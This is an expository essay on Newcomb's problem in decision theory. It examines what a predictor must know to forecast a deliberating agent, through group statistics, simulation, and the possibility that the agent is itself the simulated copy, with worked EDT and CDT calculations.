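# What a predictor must know in Newcomb's problem to forecast an agent who reasons about the forecast

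## Newcomb's problem and the assumption of a reliable predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, formulated it in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969, and Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced it to a wide audience in 1973.

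An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor examines it and forecasts its choice. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent then has ample time to think, but nothing it does can change what is in the box. It knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but it does not know the forecast.

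| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right in the top left and bottom right cells. Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but the payoffs are the same. Nozick returned to the problem in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, which Gardner printed in 1974, and suggested that the predictor might be God or a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of human psychology. In either case, it leaves the box empty for anyone it predicts will let a random event decide.

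People disagree about what to do, and most think the answer is obvious. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* to try to resolve the problem, 89 favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, five recommended some form of cheating, and 17 thought the conditions impossible or the predictor a contradiction. Newcomb favoured taking one box and Nozick favoured taking both. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls in a paper with David Wolpert that Newcomb saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

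### Where the two decision theories part

A general theory of choice supports each answer. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow explains that both theories score an act A by adding up the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of a state of the world S. EDT uses Pr(S | A), the probability of the state given that the agent does A, while CDT uses the unconditional probability Pr(S), where S is a state that A cannot affect.

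For the boxes, let R be the predictor's reliability: the probability that the forecast is correct, given the choice the agent actually makes. Suppose for now that R is the same for both choices, and that the agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the EDT sums:

One-boxing: R × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

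At R = 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, and an agent who follows EDT takes one box. The first sum is greater than the second when 2R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, so R must exceed 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated the same cutoff. It depends only on the ratio of the prizes. With a small prize K and a large prize M, the condition is R > 1/2 + K/(2M), so even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, a reliability just above 0.55 would be enough.

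Let p be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the values of p and R. The theories conflict when R is above 0.5005, and both lead to two-boxing when R is below 0.5005.

Nozick illustrated the causal way of thinking using a case with no predictor. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both an early, painful death and a leaning towards scholarship. The son would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick thought it wild to choose baseball to avoid that sign, since the choice cannot alter who the father was. On the one-boxing side, Robert Heppe, one of the letter writers, held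 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a game in which the human moves first and in the open. Nozick conceded that a parallel case settles little by itself, because whoever offers one must also explain why the original seems so much less clear.

### How reliable is reliable?

A threshold of 0.5005 is barely above chance, and Nozick required much more. In 1969 he wrote that it was crucial for the predictor to be "almost certain" to be correct, and he guessed that at a probability of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal disagrees, but he is also guessing when he says that many people would still take only one.

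Later authors assume different levels of reliability for the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright use 90 percent, as do several philosophers Neal surveys, while Arif Ahmed and Huw Price suppose 95. Gallow's review goes as low as 60. Lewis (1979) had already called extreme reliability inessential, because the two conceptions of rationality conflict even when the agent thinks the predictive process is quite poor. Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor (R = 1), and Neal sets that case aside because he cannot see how an agent could ever be certain of facing one.

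What the predictor has to know depends heavily on how accurate it must be, although Lewis is right that the accuracy hardly matters if the only aim is to set EDT against CDT. A weak correlation between some visible trait and the choice could raise a predictor's accuracy above 0.5005. A predictor that errs once in ten thousand cases must know nearly everything that affects people's choices, including whatever they think of while they sit in front of the boxes.

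### Three things that "reliable" can mean

The claim that a predictor is 99 percent reliable can mean different things. It might mean that 99 percent of all its forecasts are correct, which is overall accuracy. It might mean that the predictor is right about 99 percent of those who one-box and about 99 percent of those who two-box, which is accuracy for each choice. Or it might mean that a particular agent, given everything it knows about itself, should be 99 percent confident that the forecast about its own choice is correct, whichever choice it makes.

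Overall accuracy is by far the weakest of these. If 990 out of 1,000 people take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts "two" every time will be 99% accurate without looking at anybody.

| | People | Correct forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Two-boxers | 990 | 990 | 100% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |

This predictor has an excellent record but knows nothing about any individual. Because it never fills the opaque box, one-boxing brings $0 and two-boxing brings $1,000. An agent who follows EDT and knows how the predictor works therefore takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does, and the conflict between the two theories that made the problem interesting disappears. Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected value only if R₁ + R₂ is greater than 1.001, where R₁ is the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and R₂ is its accuracy about two-boxers.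 Here the sum is exactly 1, as it is for any predictor whose forecasts are statistically independent of the choices.

According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975) that the problem as stated has no determinate solution, because he took "highly accurate" to mean high overall accuracy, which leaves the accuracy for each choice open when far more people choose one way than the other. Neal replies that the problem can simply specify the accuracy for each choice, since that measures the predictor's skill. This repair seems right, but it means that a good track record quoted as one percentage is no evidence of skill until one also knows how the choices were divided.

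The same trick works with a constant forecast of one box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the split in Gardner's mail as 5 to 2 for one box, so a predictor who had forecast "one" for every letter writer who picked a side would have been right more than 70 percent of the time. These people were saying what they would do, with no money in front of them. High accuracy on each group does guarantee high accuracy overall, since a predictor who is right about 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers is right about 99 percent of everyone, however the choices divide. Neal also requires that the people who face the boxes include some who make each choice and some who think carefully. If all of them were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike, and forecasting their choices would be trivial.

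Accuracy for each choice still does not settle what a particular agent should expect. Suppose that in another group of 1,000 people, 900 have never heard of the problem and 100 have studied decision theory. Half of each subgroup one-boxes. The predictor is right about all the newcomers but does no better than chance with the students, whichever way they choose. Its accuracy is then 95 percent for both one-boxers and two-boxers. A student who knows these facts should nevertheless put the chance of a correct forecast about herself at one half. This is below 0.5005, so she should take both boxes even by EDT's calculation. Because the predictor is not reliable about her, she does not face Newcomb's problem, although the newcomers do.

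Neal sets a separate condition on the agent's own expectation. Nothing the agent knows, whether about its past, its headache or the progress of its deliberation, may rationally change its probability that the forecast is correct given its choice. He remarks that this is easier to believe when the predictor is extremely reliable. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, an agent can suspect that it is among the 10 percent predicted wrongly, but hardly anyone has good grounds for thinking that they are the one in ten thousand. The EDT calculations need this condition because an agent deciding what to do has to use its own probabilities, which reflect everything it knows. The literature does not always distinguish these probabilities from objective frequencies. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors call their probabilities subjective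 but rarely say how they relate to the objective frequencies.

Nozick's own stipulation, that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, was of this personal kind. He supported it with a record of correct forecasts about this agent in other situations and about other people in this one. That record is good evidence, but it includes no forecast about this agent in front of these boxes, and the agent is likely to notice the omission. An agent who reasons about the forecast in an unusual way could accept the whole record and still doubt that it applies.

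### What the agent knows about the forecast

Economics gives a further reason to doubt that the predictor would be reliable. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote a paper on British monetary policy. Statistical relations between the money stock, incomes and interest rates had looked steady in earlier data, but they broke down in the early 1970s, after the authorities had come to rely on them. Goodhart's law, as his general remark is now known, holds that an observed regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. His wording does not strictly cover Newcomb's problem, because the predictor is not trying to control anyone. The mechanism still applies, however, because a statistical regularity tends to fail once people act on the fact that it is being used.

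The predictor needs some link between what it can observe beforehand and what the agent does later. The agent knows that the predictor is using such a link and stands to gain a million dollars by showing whatever sign goes with one-boxing. Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to do their best to decide on one box if the predictor was going to examine them after they had begun to think about the problem, and some of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. A predictor would do badly with these readers unless it could tell which of their resolutions would last.

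How far an agent can mislead the predictor depends on what the agent knows. In Newcomb's problem, it knows at least that a forecast exists. Nozick made this common knowledge, meaning that the agent knows the facts, the predictor knows that the agent knows them, and so on. An agent that knows only this much can wonder what the predictor saw in it, but doesn't know which sign to fake.

An agent may also know how the predictor makes the forecast, for instance from a questionnaire or a brain scan. Neal's statement of the problem permits some knowledge of this sort. An agent that knows enough about both the method and itself may be able to work out the forecast by considering what its own answers or scan would have indicated.

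An agent who knows the forecast is in the same position as one who can see into both boxes. The choice no longer gives the agent any evidence about whether the million is there, and an agent who wants to can take whichever option the predictor did not foresee. The standard problem stipulates that the agent does not know the forecast.

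## The view that statistics about the agent's group are enough

Many philosophers regard Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), wrote that no real person has ever faced it or ever will, even with a predictor who is right only 90 percent of the time. José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who takes the problem seriously to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to trust its predictor. Neal quotes both and takes up the challenge. He thinks that someone with enough money and few scruples could build a moderately reliable predictor today, using ordinary biographical data and perhaps some crude brain measurements. It would sort people into groups and forecast from how often the members of each group take one box, without examining the agent's reasoning. This method can be called category prediction.

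The philosopher John Pollock told an earlier, simpler story of this kind in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010). He argued that the standard arguments for both choices are incomplete because they ignore how the predictor makes its forecast. He assumed that the predictor has no magical powers and must rely on some objective property that correlates with people's choices, such as a personality trait, an early childhood experience or a gene. In his story, one variant of a gene inclines people to take one box and the other inclines them to take both. The predictor fills the opaque box according to the variant it finds.

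A single gene is unlikely to have so much influence over whether people take one box or both. Neal thinks readers are right to be suspicious of such stories, and he replaces the gene with many weak correlations.

### From group rates to a forecast

Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so it would be a coincidence if philosophy graduate students, for example, took one box at exactly the same rate as everyone else. One broad trait is rarely enough, since a broad group usually contains many people who choose each way, but the predictor can combine traits. Neal's illustration uses four traits, which give 16 categories: whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The traits don't have to influence the choice. Height probably has little effect on anyone's views about decision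 theory, but shorter people are more often women, so if men and women choose differently, height is informative.

For each category i, the predictor needs to know the category's share of the population, wᵢ, and its one-boxing rate, qᵢ. The predictor then picks pᵢ, the probability with which it will forecast one-boxing for a member of that category.

It may seem odd that the predictor should forecast at random. The obvious rule is to forecast whatever most people in the category do, which makes every pᵢ either 1 or 0. With this rule, however, the predictor would be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers only by luck, and Neal wants a single reliability R that holds for both. The predictor can achieve this by randomizing in some categories, with the pᵢ chosen so that both of these fractions equal R:

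Accuracy about one-boxers: R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

Accuracy about two-boxers: R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

Each sum runs over all the categories. The denominator of the first fraction is the share of the population who would take one box, and the numerator is the share who would take one box and are forecast to do so. The second fraction does the same for two-boxers.

In Neal's worked example there are only two categories. The large group makes up 80 percent of the population and 5 percent of its members take one box. The small group makes up the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members take one box. For 1,000 people this gives:

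| | People | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Small group | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

A predictor that follows the majority in each group forecasts two-boxing for the large group and one-boxing for the small group. It is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 percent). The best way to make these two rates equal is to forecast one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9 percent of the large group. The predictor then gets five or six more one-boxers right and about 106 more two-boxers wrong, and its accuracy is 77.0 percent for both choices.

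Achieving equality this way lowers overall accuracy from 87 percent to 77 percent, which is below the 85 percent that a constant forecast of "two" would have scored. Equality also isn't needed for EDT and CDT to conflict. They conflict whenever R₁ + R₂ is greater than 1.001, and the majority rule already gives 1.627. Neal assumes equal accuracy for simplicity and accepts that the two rates could differ somewhat.

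In another of his examples, the predictor is equally accurate about both choices but wrong about nearly all the two-boxers in one category. Suppose that 10 percent of people belong to a category in which 40 percent take one box, and that nobody outside it does. The predictor can reach 94.1 percent accuracy for both choices by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1 percent of that category and two-boxing for everyone else. Out of every 1,000 people, 60 are two-boxers in this category, and the predictor is right about fewer than four of them. Its accuracy for two-boxers as a whole remains high because the other 900 are easy to forecast.

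### Collecting the rates

The predictor can estimate the shares by counting people in a sample. The one-boxing rates are harder to estimate, because people may not choose with real money as they say they would. Neal's predictor therefore has to stage fake Newcomb problems. It recruits people from each category, convinces them that its forecasts have reliability R, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants, and watches what they choose. If the observed rates would support real forecasts with that reliability, it can start making them. Otherwise it repeats the test with new people and a lower R, because the announced reliability may affect what people choose.

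Using many traits causes a different difficulty. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million categories, and the predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of people to estimate every rate by counting. Neal suggests a log-linear model, which in this case assumes that the traits and the choice interact only in pairs. The predictor then estimates 231 parameters instead of about two million. It could use the model to sort people into a few bins, such as one for people with an estimated 10 to 20 percent chance of one-boxing. Measuring the actual rate in each bin with a fresh sample would then give sound rates even if the model was quite wrong.

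Nobody has tried any of this. The nearest thing to a test that Neal discusses is an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, published in 1992. Forty people answered a series of questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. The experimenters then told them that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and forecast their choice in a Newcomb problem with stakes of about a dollar. The program did not exist. Of the participants, 65 percent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later calculated that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers.

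Neal points out that the rule was selected using the same 40 people it was scored on, so its real accuracy was probably lower. With only 26 one-boxers and 14 two-boxers, a rule picked in hindsight could score this well with little predictive power. The result is weak evidence that measurable traits correlate with the choice, although it would be surprising if none did.

### What the agent must not know

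Suppose the predictor has the rates and achieves its R. Its forecast about an agent depends only on the agent's category and the random draw, so among people in the same category, those who take one box are no more likely to find the million than those who take both. The category is said to screen off the choice from the forecast, because once the category is known, the choice gives no further information about the forecast.

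An agent who knows its own category and that category's p therefore does not face Newcomb's problem. If a member of the large group knows that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9 percent of that group, the probability that the million is there is 13.9 percent whatever the agent does. The forecast has a 13.9 percent chance of being correct if the agent takes one box and an 86.1 percent chance if it takes both. An agent who follows EDT will take both boxes, as will one who follows CDT.

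Now suppose that the agent knows all the numbers but not which group it belongs to. It starts with a 20 percent probability of being in the small group. Taking one box is evidence about this, because 110 of the 150 one-boxers are in the small group, so the probability rises to 73.3 percent. The probability that the million is there is then

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

which is R. The same reasoning gives a probability of 0.770 that the box is empty if the agent takes both. Neal shows that this holds for any number of categories, provided that the agent has no other relevant information. It is easy to believe that people don't know their category if it depends on brain volume or gene variants. It is not believable for height, age or place of birth.

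People who do know their category may still have little idea how its members choose. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first thought it obvious that one should take both boxes. Stalnaker assumed that nearly everyone would, and that a predictor could therefore be right about 90 percent of the time by forecasting "two" for everybody. He later acknowledged that he was wrong about other people, which presumably left him unsure how they choose. Someone that unsure can treat their own choice as evidence about what people like them do, and therefore about what the predictor forecast for them.

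The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the categories. Neal calculates its strength for two categories and R = 0.7. The agent first treats every one-boxing rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely in each category, then rules out the combinations of rates for which no predictor could achieve 0.7.

| Share of the population in the agent's own category | Probability that the forecast about the agent is correct |
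|---|---|
| 95% | 0.704 |
| 80% | 0.717 |
| 50% | 0.700 |
| 20% | 0.631 |
| 5% | 0.620 |

The figures are the same whether the agent takes one box or both. When the categories are equal in size, nothing distinguishes them, so knowing its own category doesn't help the agent. When the split is 80 to 20, a member of the large category should trust the forecast slightly more than R, and a member of the small category should trust it less. The two figures still average 0.7 across the population. An agent who doesn't know the shares, and has no more reason to think its category large than small, should also use 0.7.

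Firm opinions about how its own category chooses can lower an agent's confidence in the forecast further. In Neal's most extreme case, an agent in the 20 percent category should put the probability of a correct forecast at 0.769 if it takes one box and only 0.287 if it takes both. EDT still favours one-boxing here, because the two figures add up to 1.056. But this agent expects the predictor to be wrong if it takes both boxes, which is not the situation Nozick described.

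*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) illustrates how easily an agent can know too much with a story about two contestants on a game show. Each has had an interview with Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 percent of the time. The first contestant, a single working parent, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind. Cassandra asked the student only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

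Neal objects that this student is not facing Newcomb's problem, because she can work out that the box is empty before she chooses. She knows her category, and she knows from her scoffing friends how people in it choose. Neal fixes the story by supposing that she has only just left a career in military intelligence and has not heard what other philosophy students think. She can then infer something about their choices from her own, so long as she considers herself a typical philosophy student.

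Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, examines a predictor that has all the agent's information and more. The predictor calculates the probability that the agent will take one box and puts the large prize in the box with that probability. Two-boxing has the higher expected reward if the agent expects the extra information to reveal little about its decision, while one-boxing does if the agent believes that this information makes the predictor almost omniscient. Neal's predictor knows almost nothing of what the agent knows about itself, but it can manage with one relevant fact that the agent lacks, which may be the agent's category or how members of that category choose.

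### The agent who thinks itself untypical

The former intelligence officer could still refuse to trust Cassandra, whose record with philosophy students in general may not extend to the few who share this background. Anyone can reason this way, since everyone knows much about themselves that no questionnaire covers. Neal mentions someone who grew up with fringe religious beliefs and thinks they changed how she reasons. He also mentions someone who, in front of the boxes, thinks of a seemingly clever and unusual argument for taking both. Such a person may well doubt that a predictor who knows only her category anticipated the argument.

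Neal replies that private knowledge of this kind doesn't always matter. He adds a trait that the agent knows about and the predictor does not, again with two categories and R = 0.7. He assumes that the one-boxing rates in the four combinations of category and trait are independent, and that the agent knows nothing about them beyond what R implies. If half the population has the trait, the agent should still assign probability 0.7 to the forecast being correct. If the agent belongs to a 20 percent minority, the probability falls to 0.562. If the agent doesn't know whether its trait is rare or common, the probability is again 0.7.

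The predictor can also make it harder for agents to think they are special by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that a trait rare in the population is common within the category.

This reply works for agents who don't know how unusual they are, but people who raise the objection usually think they know. A figure of 0.562 is enough for EDT to favour one box, though it is below the 0.6 at which Nozick guessed everybody would take both. Under Neal's assumptions, the figure would fall towards one half as the trait became rarer. A few people hardly affect their category's one-boxing rate, so one person's choice would be almost no evidence about that rate.

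The objection relies on the assumption that the rates are independent. If former intelligence officers who take up philosophy choose much as other philosophy students do, the officer's choice remains good evidence about the forecast, however few such officers there are. Neal also tries a version in which the category and the trait each raise or lower the one-boxing rate. In that version, an agent who suspects that its trait is the less common one should still trust the forecast with probability 0.68. So the strength of the objection depends on whether the unusual feature affects this particular choice. Most unusual features probably don't affect it much, but a new argument about what to do with the boxes does, because an agent who accepts the argument will act on it.

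Neal accepts that this is a difficulty. He is almost certain that a predictor could forecast both one-boxers and two-boxers with a reliability substantially above 0.5005, but he calls private knowledge the biggest threat to the agent's trust in the forecast. He ends by saying that his argument only requires that a realistic case be easy to imagine, a weaker claim than the one he opens with, that such cases are actually feasible. He also doubts that categories can ever give near-certainty, because a choice may depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts to reach a reliability of 0.9999.

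### Which choice Neal recommends

Neal recommends taking both boxes whenever the predictor bases its forecast on categories the agent belongs to. The forecast tends to match the choice because the agent shares genes, schooling or reading, for example, with the people whose choices the predictor recorded. Nothing the agent does in front of the boxes can change any of this. The agent should therefore take both boxes, even though they should then expect the opaque box to be empty.

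He supports this with a version that has only one category. The predictor finds out what most people in the population would do and makes that forecast for everyone. The agent learns that the one-boxing rate is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which. Suppose that it starts by thinking these equally likely and considers itself typical. If it takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority, and therefore that the million is there, is

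(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, the probability that the opaque box is empty is 0.8 if the agent takes both boxes. EDT and CDT therefore conflict, even though the predictor makes the same forecast about everybody. The agent's choice is evidence about the forecast simply because the agent doesn't know which forecast the predictor always makes.

In this version either everyone finds a million or nobody does, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. This makes one-boxing look bad, and Neal hopes that the intuition will carry over to the standard problem. It may not carry over completely, because in his example with 77.0 percent accuracy, one-boxers leave with $770,000 on average and two-boxers with $231,000, and people who favour one box will say that this difference is the reason to take one box.

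Viger and colleagues also think that the choice and the forecast have a common cause, the agent's psychological make-up, yet they recommend taking one box. They argue that a rational person's mental states have to cohere over time, so the choice cannot be separated from the dispositions that Cassandra detected earlier. They compare the choice to a golfer's follow-through, which happens after the ball has gone, though leaving it out would spoil the shot. Their argument is more convincing when the predictor detects whatever settles the choice. Neal's predictor looked only at the agent's group, and a member of the large group does not join the small one by taking one box.

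Pollock argued for taking both boxes by adding a genetic test to his story. Before choosing, the agent can find out which variant of the gene it has, for free in one version of the story and for $500 in another. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that an agent who knows its variant should take both boxes. Since this holds whichever variant it has, he concluded that an untested agent should also take both boxes and should not pay for the test.

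Not everyone shares his intuition about the untested agent. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a predictor who has looked only at the agent's DNA, and presumes that most readers of the online forum LessWrong would take one box.

In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed replied to Pollock that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. The agent regards its choice as a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so it can be rational to take one box without the test and both boxes after it. Anyone who assumes that this difference has no practical importance has already assumed that EDT is wrong.

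This seems a fair answer, but it commits Ahmed to the awkward conclusion that an agent who follows EDT should refuse the test even when it is free, and should pay a good deal not to hear the result. Suppose that half the population has each variant and that the forecast is right 90 percent of the time for each choice. An agent who takes the test will go on to take both boxes, and its expected winnings are $501,000. If it follows EDT and takes one box without the test, it expects $900,000. Neal thinks that EDT would recommend buying the test in a parallel case, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but at least for the boxes, the calculation favours refusing it. However, the agent may not be able to avoid learning the result. If the gene works by giving people a first inclination towards one choice, an agent who notices its own inclination has already learned much of what the test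 would show. This is the idea behind the "tickle defence" of EDT.

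## The view that the predictor must run the agent's reasoning

Sorting people by their traits may get a predictor well above chance, but Nozick wanted one that is almost certain to be right. Neal thinks that finer categories would not make it that accurate. Adding traits, down to the strengths of individual synapses, would improve its forecasts for a while. But no two people are alike at that level of detail, so the predictor would have no group of similar people whose choices it could count, and even a sophisticated statistical model fitted to other people would make poor use of the measurements. The predictor would have to know how brains work and calculate what the agent's brain will do.

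It would also have to allow for accidents, such as a memory that surfaces or a pencil that breaks. Neal (2006) gave an earlier form of the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. People feel that any part of their memories could affect what they do. Many actions are easy to forecast, but he thought the choice in Newcomb's problem must be hard to forecast for at least some people. He left it to anyone who disagreed to give at least a hint of how such accurate forecasts could be made without simulation and without backward causation, which Nozick had excluded.

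### Lewis's replica

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, called simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence". To find out whether Lewis will take the thousand dollars, one makes a replica of him, puts it in a replica of his situation and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or a pattern of bits in a computer or of beads on an abacus that corresponds to him in the right way. The million only has to depend on the replica's choice, which the agent must be unable to influence. The replica could therefore choose at the same time as the agent or afterwards, and nobody has to think of its choice as a forecast.

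Lewis thought that even a poor replica could be enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. Another person in the same position may be similar enough, which is why he regarded the Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. A more reliable replica has to match the agent more closely, but only "in the respects relevant to my decision". To copy only those respects, a predictor has to know which they are.

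### "You-complete"

Nobody can know in advance which of an agent's thoughts will affect the choice, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). He imagines an agent whose mind wanders to a summer camp counsellor who once told him off for hiding candy bars. To test the predictor, the agent counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor could have forecast the choice only by forecasting the memory, the decision to count and the rule about odd numbers.

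Aaronson calls the predictor's task "you-complete". The term plays on complexity theory, where a method for solving a complete problem would also solve every other problem in its class. He thinks anyone who can reliably forecast how many boxes a person will take could forecast anything else about that person, and must therefore be running what amounts to a copy of them.

One reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast a single choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the agent can base the choice on any feeling or childhood memory, so a predictor who can forecast the choice must be able to forecast all of these. Another reader pointed out that people have limited powers of computation and cannot base a decision on anything whatsoever. Aaronson then said more carefully that the predictor must be able to forecast the choice and whatever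 else about the agent or its surroundings the choice might depend on. This is close to Lewis's condition, and it leaves open how much of the agent the predictor must be able to forecast.

Part of the argument also depends on a definition. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, like the blog post, defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a perfect predictor contains a copy of the agent, however the predictor works. The definition doesn't imply that the copy has thoughts or experiences, and whether it does matters for what the agent should do.

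### What a simulating predictor must know

The predictor first needs to know the agent's state at the time of the examination in enough detail to work out the agent's later thoughts, and must learn this without changing those thoughts. It also needs a detailed description of the room where the agent will deliberate, including objects such as a pencil. The room must be isolated from outside, since a noise from the street could start a new train of thought. Finally, the predictor needs a way to calculate how the agent and the room will develop together, and a computer that can do so faster than real time, so that the boxes are ready before the agent sits down. If the computer is too slow, Neal suggests that the predictor could slow down time for the agent by placing the agent in a strong gravitational field, which is physically possible but utterly impractical.

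This is an enormous amount of information, but it leaves out much of what category prediction requires. The predictor does not have to know what anyone else chose, stage fake Newcomb problems, or understand why the agent finds one argument better than another. It does have to keep the agent from using its computer, because an agent that could run the forecast could do the opposite of what it predicted.

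No existing technology comes close to the measurements or computing power needed to simulate an agent molecule by molecule. In a world that obeyed classical physics, it would be possible in principle, because a predictor could measure every molecule as precisely as it liked without disturbing anything. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. As Aaronson (2013) explains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, under the no-cloning theorem no physical procedure can take a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. Measuring the system reveals only part of the information about its state and destroys the rest.

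The theorem would not matter if thinking depended only on fairly coarse features of the brain, such as the strengths of synapses, which can presumably be copied. But if tiny quantum details sometimes decided whether a neuron fired, and these differences grew into different thoughts, the theorem would matter. Aaronson regards which of these is true as a large unsolved scientific question, and says one can easily imagine either answer in a world consistent with known physics.

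Neal guesses that a simulation could produce a conscious being quite similar to the agent, but that for some agents this being would often choose differently. When a decision depends on the exact strength or timing of a reaction, a small error in the simulation could change the result. A predictor with imperfect measurements might run several simulations and predict the majority choice.

The source of a predictor's errors matters as much as their number. In 2006 Neal imagined a highly accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. These mistakes are equally likely for every agent, so no agent has reason to think it can beat the predictor. But if the simulation itself fails whenever someone thinks of a particular argument, a person who has just thought of that argument has good reason to doubt the forecast. The former intelligence officer raised this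 difficulty for category prediction, and simulation removes it only if it is good enough to include the unusual argument.

Running the agent's reasoning is much easier if the agent is a computer program. Engineers design digital computers so that their states can be copied exactly, despite the quantum physics of the hardware. If the program deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, the predictor can run a duplicate in the same environment on a faster machine and forecast the choice perfectly. Neal does not count this as the standard Newcomb problem, which is about how humans should decide. He also doubts that the right answer for a program must be the right answer for a person, because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

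### The agent who may be the copy

If the predictor can simulate a human being closely, then on a functionalist view the simulated person is conscious, because a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulated person remembers the same life as the original, sees the same two boxes, and feels the pinch if it pinches itself to check that it is real. An agent who knows how the predictor works therefore cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such replicas without apparently noticing this.

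The copy's choice does cause the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Neal assumes that the agent wants the original to have the money even if it is itself the copy. The original then receives:

| | Agent is the original; the copy took one | Agent is the original; the copy took both | Agent is the copy; the original will take one | Agent is the copy; the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
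| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every column, so a follower of CDT has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. The gain depends only on whether the agent is the original or the copy, and nothing the agent knows favours either. At even odds, the expected gain from taking one box is

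½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box. The predictor's reliability R does not appear in the calculation, because the copy's choice determines what goes into the box whatever the original does later. EDT also recommends taking one box, with a gain of R × $999,000. When R is close to 1, this is nearly twice the gain under CDT, because an agent who takes one box also has reason to expect its counterpart to do the same. If both take one box, the original is $999,000 better off than if both take two, or $499,500 for each choice.

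The odds do not have to be even. If q is the agent's probability of being the copy, taking one box has the higher expected value under CDT when q × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000, which is true whenever q is greater than 1 in 1,001.

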